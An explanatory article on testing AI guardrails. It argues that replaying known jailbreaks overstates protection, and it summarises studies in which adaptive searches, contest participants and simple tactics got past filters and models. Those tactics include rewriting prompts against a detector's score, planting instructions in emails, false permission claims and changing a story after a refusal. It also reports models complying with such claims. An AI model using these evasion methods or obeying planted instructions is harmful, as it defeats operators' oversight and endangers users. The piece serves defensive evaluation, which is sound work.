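# Acceptance testing of AI guardrails: why replaying known attacks is not enough, and what to do instead

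## What a guardrail does and what a replay test checks

A guardrail is a filter that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block them. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to the text they receive. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not reliably stop people who try to get around it, so operators add a filter that works independently of the model. Cloud providers include guardrails in their platforms, security companies sell them, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

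An organisation that buys a guardrail runs an acceptance test to decide whether the delivered product meets the agreed requirement. A common and quick version is the replay test, in which the tester sends the guardrail attack prompts that are already public and counts how many it blocks. The meaning of that count depends on where the guardrail sits in the system, how it reaches a decision and what the tester counts as a block.

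### Where the filter sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on guardrails, sorts them by when they act. A filter before the model checks the incoming text and can reject it before the model uses any computation on it. A filter after the model checks the answer, where any harmful content is already written out, but the user has to wait for the check. Other filters examine the model's internal state while it computes. In all three cases, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful answer.

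Some products check both the prompt and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in small batches, together with the prompt. The researchers asked people to attack this filter and an older pair of filters, one for prompts and one for answers alone. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the combined filter. The combined filter's rate was about half that of the older pair, but two cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

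AI agents, which act through tools such as a mailbox, a search engine or a database, need filtering in more places. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. An email the agent opens through a mail tool arrives as returned content, so a filter on user input never checks it.

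How a guardrail is configured matters as much as which product is chosen. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, so tool traffic passes unscanned if the agent's guardrail has no controls for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar gap in chains of agents. Input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the last, so a developer who wants to check a tool call in the middle has to attach the check to the tool itself.

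### How a filter reaches a decision

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules, which search the text for listed keywords or character patterns. The score is either match or no match. Rules are fast, and anyone can see why one fired, but Wang and colleagues note that they fail on attacks that depart from the listed patterns.

A small trained classifier is a compact neural network that has learned from examples labelled malicious or benign. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documents one with 86 million parameters, compared with billions in a typical language model. The classifier computes one number for "benign" and one for "malicious". The operator can take the larger as the verdict, or convert the pair into a score between 0 and 1 and choose a cutoff. The classifier handles up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so the operator has to split longer documents into segments and scan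 each one. Meta built it only to flag text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. A tester may therefore see plainly harmful questions pass even when the classifier is working as designed.

Other guardrails use a language model as a judge. The operator appends the text to a fixed prompt that asks for a verdict, and software extracts the verdict from the reply. In OpenAI's example, the judge returns a yes-or-no field, and "yes" stops the run. This set-up has no numerical score to adjust, but the operator can sometimes make the guardrail stricter or looser by choosing which labels count as unsafe. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 freely available filters, including Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Qwen Guard caught 84% of the unsafe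 prompts when they counted "controversial" as unsafe, but only 47% when they counted it as safe.

Activation probes work on numbers inside the protected model. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The most basic probe multiplies the activations xⱼ of each token by learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

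score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b )

If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system intervenes. Averaging works poorly on long inputs because thousands of harmless lines can outweigh a few harmful ones, and this probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result missed 3%. Probes need very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but they require access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually lack.

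Suppliers also chain these methods. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, text with a low probe score passes, text with a high score is treated as an attack, and only text with a score in between goes to a judge model, which handles about 8% of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also put a probe first, followed by a combination of detectors that needs more compute, and their system flags 0.05% of production traffic. In a chained product, two blocked prompts may have triggered different detectors.

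### Attacks and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets an AI system to do what its operator forbids. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and these turn it against its user or operator. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, uses the terms differently. It calls planted instructions indirect prompt injection, uses direct prompt injection for cases where the user's own prompt alters the model's behaviour, and treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. According to the security company Akamai, prompt injection kept first place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications, with a wider definition. For testing, the useful distinction is whether a user writes the hostile text in the chat window or an outsider plants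 it in a document.

Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages through a filter, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the guardrail flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 0.5%. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the guardrail blocks an input. With a lower threshold, the same filter might catch 96 attacks but also stop 300 harmless messages.

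A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Meta reports that its current classifier caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while the previous version caught only 21.2% at the same false positive rate. Yet the current and previous versions score almost the same on a common measure of performance across all thresholds, at 0.998 and 0.987 out of 1.

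Setting the threshold is partly a judgement about whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse. Kramár and colleagues gave errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and false alarms affect everyone else. Harsh and colleagues took the opposite view and ranked filters by detection rate. Their top-ranked filter, Qwen Guard, also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts, a rate that would make it unusable in most offices. But false positive rates depend on which harmless inputs are tested, and this one probably overstates the problem for ordinary business text. All the safe prompts came from a single collection of snippets scored for toxicity, and roughly four fifths of them scored not far below the cutoff for "unsafe".

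The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Suppose the model refuses 6 of the 10 attacks that passed the filter in the table. Then 4 of the 100 attempts succeed, a rate of 4% per attempt, although 10% got past the guardrail. Because these two measures can differ, Wang and colleagues keep them separate. If the 100 attempts were five tries at each of 20 goals, and each of the four successes achieved a different goal, the attack success rate per goal is 20%. A supplier could truthfully report any of these three figures from the same log.

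### A replay test, step by step

An employee at a company that has just installed a guardrail takes 50 jailbreak prompts from a public collection such as JailbreakHub, from which Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts for their experiments. The employee pastes each prompt into the company's assistant and counts 49 refusals. The purchasing department reads "98% blocked" and accepts the product.

The result is useful because it suggests that the filter is connected and switched on, can stop text at the point where the employee typed it, and detects these 49 prompts at its current settings. A bad result would have been even more useful. If 30 famous attacks had gone through, the company would have known within an hour that something was wrong with the product or the installation.

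Even the modest conclusion needs one check, because a refusal in the chat window does not show which component refused. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, distinguishes three cases: a classifier intervenes, an input check returns an error, or the model declines in ordinary text. The classifier's refusal carries its own code in the response, but a person who reads only the chat window may not see it. The employee could have counted 49 refusals that all came from the model while the guardrail was switched off. To find out which component refused, the employee can read the guardrail's log or repeat the test without the guardrail.

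Several things remain unknown after a clean replay test:

- Nobody knows how the filter treats harmless messages. All 50 inputs were attacks, so a filter that blocked every message would have scored 50 out of 50.
- The other entry points are untested. Text typed into the chat window does not pass through the controls on emails, web pages or tool results.
- The one prompt that got through may have done no harm, if the model refused it, or it may have worked completely. A count of blocks does not distinguish the two.
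- The score covers prompts that the supplier could have found as easily as the employee did, and may have used in training. Meta states that it trained its classifier on a large body of known attacks.
- The employee sent each prompt once and moved on. An attacker who meets a block can change the prompt and try again.

### The EICAR test file

Antivirus users have been able to run a modest version of this check since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, is a harmless 68-character program that most antivirus products, by agreement, treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* says the file is for users who want "some way of checking that they have deployed their software correctly". It spares them from testing with real viruses in a working office, which EICAR compares to setting fire to the dustbin to see whether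 the smoke detector works.

People nevertheless began to use the file to judge how good a product was. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, objected in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016). A product can detect the file with a few lines of logic that check whether it begins with the 68 characters, is no longer than 128, and contains only blank space after the first 68. Those checks don't help it detect real malware. When a product detects the file, AMTSO writes, that "doesn't even prove it detects any real viruses", and "installation check file" would have been a better name.

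A close counterpart for AI guardrails appeared in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, which gave developers a special string that triggered a refusal so they could check how their own software handled one. The current edition no longer includes the string.

Unlike the EICAR file, the published jailbreaks in a replay test are real attacks. Blocking them prevents some real misuse, and a trained classifier that detects them may also detect similar attacks. But a public test can lose this advantage. AMTSO gives the example of Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware behaviour to test whether products could detect it. Suppliers wrote detections for the Spycar programs themselves, and the test was no longer much use for evaluation.

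Buyers can still borrow an idea from EICAR, which offers its test file inside an archive, and inside an archive within another archive, to show how many layers a scanner checks. A tester can similarly place one well-known prompt in the chat window, an email, an attachment and a web page that the agent opens. These four inputs show which of the four paths the guardrail covers, whereas 50 prompts in the chat window would test only one.

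### Three separate questions

Does the filter block known attacks? A replay test can answer this for the prompts it contains.

To test whether a guardrail blocks new attacks from people who have not studied it, the tester needs attacks that the supplier has not seen. The test can still be static, meaning that its attacks are fixed before it begins, as long as they stay secret. The result can differ sharply from the replay score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks and 42.5% of newly written ones. They call the newer set "adaptive red teaming", but in its final form a language model rewrote each attack in a single pass, with no rounds of feedback and revision.

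The last question is whether the guardrail blocks attackers who adapt to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the particular defence, so a list of prompts written beforehand can't test this. Someone has to attack the product, see what happens and revise the attack. Meta's documentation illustrates the difference between this question and the previous one. The 97.5% detection rate comes from a private benchmark that Meta designed to include unfamiliar types of attack, but Meta also lists among the classifier's limitations that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to bypass it.

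## How replay scores compare with results against adaptive attackers

Several research teams have run fixed and adaptive attacks against the same defences. In most of their comparisons, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often, and some defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks stopped very few of the adaptive ones. But the researchers often had better feedback than a real attacker would get.

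Some of this evidence comes from tests of guardrails, and some from tests of models that developers have trained or instructed to resist attacks. The guardrail results are more directly relevant to someone buying a filter, but the model results are still useful because most filters are trained models too and can have similar weaknesses.

### Twelve defences and one automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) provides the broadest comparison. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. The main method was an automated search in which a language model keeps rewriting earlier attempts. The team also used a version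 of this search that trains the attacking model, an optimisation method that needs access to the target's internals, and human attackers.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent reads. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded on more than 95% of the attack goals. RPO, which adds an instruction optimised against jailbreaks, failed on 98%.

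Three more defenses train the model itself. MetaSecAlign is a Llama model with extra training against prompt injection. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which rely on similar training, failed in every case the team tested.

Two defenses depend on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while reading the suspect text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of attack. Its developers reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search succeeded on 76% of goals when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and on 95% when it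 had information about how MELON works.

The remaining four are guardrails: Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Meta's Prompt Guard (described in the previous section). With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three.

The table shows the defences the team placed around Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a single template published with AgentDojo, so that column is close to a replay test. The search could use up to 800 queries per goal.

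| Defence | Goals the fixed attack achieves | Goals the search achieves | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks the agent completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
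| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

These figures do not all fit the pattern of a jump from 1% to 95%. Prompt Guard and Model Armor were barely better than no defence, even against the published template, so a buyer who replayed it would have seen a poor result and had good reason to ask questions. Only PIGuard's replay result would have been misleading, since the template never worked against it but the search succeeded on 71% of goals. PIGuard held up better than the others, but the agent behind it completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% when it had no filter.

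When the team used GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, the template failed against every defence, but it also failed with no defence in place. A buyer testing any of these filters in front of GPT-5 Mini with the template would have recorded a perfect score that was not due to the filter. The search still succeeded on 75% of goals against the unprotected model, and on 49% to 81% with one of the four guardrails in front of it.

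According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors failed because many of the successful texts did not look harmful or openly try to override the user's instructions. A detector could flag them only by also flagging far more ordinary text. This is a particular problem for Prompt Guard, which Meta designed to catch explicit attempts to override instructions.

### What human attackers added

The same team ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed the text they wanted to plant into a web page, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

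In 29 scenarios, contest participants and the automated search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the participants, because it treats up to several hundred people as a single attacker, while the search had only one run per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

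A tester who ran only the automated search would therefore have passed about nine scenarios that a person could break. An adaptive test may find nothing because the attacker was not good enough.

Most individual attempts in the contest failed. In the challenge that used Prompt Guard, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind the filter. A per-attempt success rate could make such a system look fairly safe, even though attackers who kept trying got through.

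### Other tests of filters

Some months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Illinois had reached a similar result with a much better-informed attacker. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, including their internal workings. They tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small open models. Against each defence, more than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

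Three of those eight defences are filters. One of them, a Protect AI classifier, flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the researchers optimised the attack text against it, it flagged 1% of the attacks on one agent and 10% of those on the other. A language model acting as judge caught 34% of the original attacks on one agent and 72% on the other, but almost none of the optimised attacks.

This kind of attack needs a copy of the filter. An attacker can download some filters, but usually cannot get the internals of one that runs on the supplier's servers. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence separately and did not measure how many harmless inputs the filters blocked.

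Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest tested filters under conditions closer to those of a real email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports that 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised email. Participants knew which defences were in place and faced no penalty for failed attempts. They could not see the assistant's output, but the organisers told them which steps each attempt had completed, such as getting past the filter.

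After the contest, the organisers replayed 25,323 emails from its main phase that had made the assistant use its email tool, whether or not a filter had caught them. We can therefore compare each type of filter's detection rate on a fixed set of attacks with the share of teams that eventually got past it. The team figures below come from the contest's fourth level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. At that level, attackers also had to extract a confidential number from another email. The attempt counts are averages over all levels.

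| Defence | Detection rate in replay | Teams that got through | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker (a probe on the model's activations) | 76% | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 99.8% | 17% | – |

The replay ranked the filters in the right order. But about a third of the teams that attacked the judge beat it, even though it had detected 99.4% of the replayed attacks. A filter that misses six attacks in a thousand will stop nearly everyone who tries once, but a team that sends several hundred emails and learns something from each has a good chance of getting one through.

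The replay score also depended on when the attacks were written. The organisers later strengthened the defences and ran a second phase, which drew new attacks. The newer version of the text classifier caught 68% of the attacks from the main phase and 49% of those from the second.

That second phase produced the best result for filters in any of these studies. In five weeks and 90,916 submissions, nobody got past the full set of defences in front of GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking detectors does not solve the underlying problem, and their attacks got past several detectors combined. The contest shows that a stack can still hold for weeks against motivated people, at least when they all pursue one narrow goal. The organisers changed so many components at once that they cannot say which ones made the difference.

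Google DeepMind's tests include two cases in which adaptive attacks had little success. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three automated attack methods. The attacker tried to make the assistant leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The team first optimised attacks against the undefended model and reused them on the defended versions, then repeated the optimisation with each defence in place. The study shares seven authors with the 12-defence comparison, so the two are not fully independent.

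The adaptive attack matched or beat the reused one in 16 of the 24 combinations. With one method, the success rate against Spotlighting rose from 18% to 82%. With another, the rate against a filter that has the model review its own response rose from 21% to 66%.

A different filter, which compares the assistant's response with the user's request, did much better. It never reads the retrieved text, so an attacker cannot address it directly. The reused attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and the adaptive ones at most 3%. A warning added to the end of the prompt also held up fairly well, with attacks succeeding 11% of the time in the worst case. Shi and colleagues suspect that both defences benefited from a simple test in which the attacker needed only one extra tool call.

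In the other eight combinations, the adaptive attack did worse than the reused one. Against a filter that checks whether the response follows instructions in the retrieved text, one method's success rate fell from 68% with the reused attack to 5% with the adaptive one. The search probably got stuck, even though successful attacks existed, because the defended system gave it little useful guidance. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both reused and adaptive attacks.

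These results also weaken the case for using replays to rank products. With the same attack method, Spotlighting did far better than this filter against reused attacks (18% against 68%) but far worse against adaptive ones (82% against 5%).

### Tests of models without a separate filter

Training a model against known attacks can improve its resistance to those attacks far more than its resistance to new ones. Shi and colleagues saw this in Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist prompt injection. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the team attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, its best method succeeded 54% of the time in an email scenario and 95% in a calendar scenario. Training still reduced the average success rate across the team's three attack methods by about 47%. The team acknowledges that the first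 test alone would have led it to overestimate the model's robustness.

MetaSecAlign shows the same pattern across three studies. Attackers succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks with fixed templates. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, which people had written to beat other models, the rate was 32%. Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against this model specifically and reached 96%. The tasks differ, so the three rates aren't directly comparable, but better attacks exposed more of the weakness even before anyone adapted them to the target.

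In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published a similar test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent tested ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated workplace and measured them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular company's set-up.

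Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests could come from the number of tries, because an adaptive attacker makes many and a replay makes one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the ICML machine-learning conference, separates the effect of more tries from the effect of adapting. It set three recent models against each other as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, with 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what had happened in earlier ones, while the defender started afresh each time. Attackers had won 0% to 1% of contests after one round, depending on the defending model, and 8% to 17% after 15 rounds, when the rate was still rising.

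In three of the scenarios, the researchers then gave some attackers the same 15 tries but no memory of earlier attempts. Those attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. In this sample, learning from the target made the difference.

Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. Most replay tests resemble the second case, because they use published attacks that were developed against a different system.

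Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model it first beat. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while sequences that had beaten Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 trials against GPT-5.4. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern in a public contest with more than 400 participants and 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Participants beat all 13 models at least once. A strong system can therefore easily pass a replay set made up of attacks that worked on weak systems and still have weaknesses of its own.

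### How strong the attackers were

Defenders of replay testing can fairly object that few companies face attackers like these. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could work at all, not how hard it was to break. Their search also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt against the four guardrails. A stranger who emails a company's assistant normally gets no such score and may not learn whether the filter stopped the message.

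However, successful attacks often took few queries or little money. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search against a guardrail took between 21 and 46 queries. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. Attackers didn't always need a confidence score either, since participants in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran succeeded without knowing whether a filter was present. Those participants could watch the agent work, which most outsiders can't do. But an attacker who can download the filter, or open an account with its supplier, can practise in private and get feedback there.

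Filters also make attacks harder in ways that success rates may not show. In the main phase of Microsoft's contest, about 19% of the emails flagged by a filter had made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of the emails that got past. Participants who disguised their instructions well enough to escape detection often made them too weak to work on the model. A company that reads its logs may also have time to notice an attacker during hundreds of failed attempts.

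Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value in "blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". If most real attackers are unsophisticated, a filter that stops only simple attacks could still prevent most of the harm. Replaying published attacks might then seem a reasonable test, because unskilled attackers would presumably use them.

### What real attackers typed

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs that AI coding tools and chat assistants had left on attackers' machines. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the equipment they were attacking or described the work as a security contest. Others split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. The researchers found no sophisticated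 encoding or elaborate tricks.

This supports the claim that most attackers are unsophisticated, but the evidence has limits. Talos doesn't count how often each approach worked. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so skilled attackers may be under-represented. Talos uses "guardrails" loosely, for any safeguard in the AI tools, and the failures it describes are mostly models complying with requests. The attackers typed their own requests, so the logs contain no evidence about instructions planted in emails or web pages.

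The attackers did harm despite their low skill. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes one who used an AI-assisted system to scan 9,180 machines on the internet and took credentials and source code from 54 systems. Talos judged this attacker to be a novice-to-intermediate developer.

The simple attacks in the logs do not justify replay testing, because a simple attack has not necessarily been published. A false claim to own a server, for example, is an ordinary sentence about the attacker's own project. It is unlikely to appear in a collection of famous jailbreaks, and a filter that recognises every prompt in the collection may still miss it.

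Unskilled attackers also adapt. One man in the Talos logs was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The AI tool objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service. He argued that the mailing was legal, but the tool kept its main objection. He then claimed that the recipients were former users of his site, and the tool dropped the objection. Changing a story after a refusal is an adaptive attack that requires no technical knowledge.

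Simple claims are also difficult for a filter because honest people make them. A security engineer may own the server, have permission to test it, and say so in the same words an attacker would use. A filter that blocked every such message would stop these attacks but also obstruct the people it was supposed to protect. To test a filter against unsophisticated attackers, a buyer needs newly written simple attacks and harmless requests that resemble them.

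### What a buyer can conclude from the score

If many published attacks get past the guardrail, the objection about unusually skilled researchers does not apply, because anyone can copy those attacks. Once the buyer has ruled out a faulty installation and confirmed that the supplier claims to stop this type of attack, the buyer can postpone adaptive testing until the supplier has fixed the problem.

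If the filter blocks nearly all the replayed attacks, the buyer has some protection against people who copy prompts from the internet. The score does not estimate how well the filter will do against anyone who writes a new attack or changes one that failed.

Very different products can get the same high score on replayed attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard and at most 0.4% of the time against the Google DeepMind filter that compares the response with the user's request. Under adaptive attack, the success rate rose to 71% for PIGuard and to at most 3% for the Google DeepMind filter. The two teams used different tasks and search methods, so these figures do not settle which filter is better. But a buyer who had seen only the fixed-attack results would have had no reason to expect such different results under adaptive attack.

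## Why high scores on public attack sets mislead

Adaptive attackers beat filters partly by revising failed prompts, but a score on public prompts can overstate how well a filter handles new attacks even from people who never revise anything. The filter may have trained on the test prompts or on similar ones. It may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt comes from, which doesn't help against attacks from elsewhere. Or the prompts may be so easy to stop that nearly every product does.

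### Familiar prompts

Published attack prompts make convenient training data. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research trained several classifiers on 18 public prompt collections for *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), including XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that other groups use to compare finished filters. They kept a fifth of each collection for testing and documented the split. A supplier could train on XSTest without disclosing it and then quote an impressive score on it, and a buyer would have no easy way to find out.

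*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. It measured accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guardrail classified correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The other guardrails also did worse on the new prompts, by between 6 and 46 percentage points.

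Most of the new prompts present a questionable request as part of someone's job, such as academic research or corporate security testing. Across all the guardrails, 87% of the harmful prompts with a business setting got through, as did 74% of those with a research setting. Between 8% and 24% of the harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a well-known public benchmark, got through, depending on the category.

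Training on the public prompts would explain this pattern, but Young acknowledges that the pattern does not prove the guardrails were trained on them. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. JailbreakBench prompts are mostly outright requests for something harmful, while the new prompts include a plausible reason for the request, so a filter that had seen neither set might still do worse on the new one. Young also chose the new prompts and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to work.

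Some of the new prompts are ambiguous. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks how a company would detect a disinformation campaign and limit the damage. Young puts the chemicals question in a group of ten "boundary cases", and nearly all the errors in that group were scored as a guardrail letting a harmful prompt through. Yet many people would say that a filter should let a safety question through. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another, but a particular buyer may disagree with them about what to block.

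The accuracy figures also exaggerate the drop for some products, because harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, which may be no drop at all. These are ranges because the totals do not show how it classified the ten new harmless prompts. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation gives a fall from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so its drop is real, whether the cause is familiarity or style.

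### Using public scores to rank products

Public scores could be too high and still help a buyer choose, as long as the products that do best on public prompts also do best on new ones. Young does not test this directly, but the published results for nine of the ten guardrails make it possible to check. In the table, d is the difference between a guardrail's rank on public prompts and its rank on new ones.

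| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Rank, public | Rank, new | d² | Harmless prompts not let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 1 | 5 | 16 | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 5 | 9 | 16 | 10% |
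| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 6 | 1 | 25 | 36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 8 | 2 | 36 | 34% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3% |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 108, so for n = 9 guardrails:

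ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 108 / (9 × 80) = 0.10

On these figures, the public ranking is almost no guide to the ranking on new prompts. But two guardrails account for more than half of the 108. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B rank first and second on the new prompts, and both fail to let through more than a third of harmless prompts. That costs them heavily on the public set, where 38% of the prompts are harmless, and very little on the new set, where 7% are. Without these two, and with the remaining seven ranked afresh, the squared differences add up to 18:

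ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / (7 × 48) = 0.68

Leaving out inconvenient cases after seeing the result is dubious, so we should also check the explanation with all nine guardrails included. If we assume each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall, we can estimate its detection rate on the harmful prompts in each set. The rank correlation between the two sets' estimated rates is about 0.6. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from combining attacks and harmless prompts into a single accuracy figure.

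Samples of nine and seven models are small. If two rankings of seven products were unrelated, a correlation of 0.68 or stronger, positive or negative, would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. Some ranks also depend on very small differences. For example, LlamaGuard-3-8B beat Nemotron-Safety-8B on the new set by one prompt.

The public scores separated the stronger guardrails from the weaker ones but did not help to choose among the stronger ones. The three guardrails that scored above 80% on public prompts ranked in the opposite order on the new prompts.

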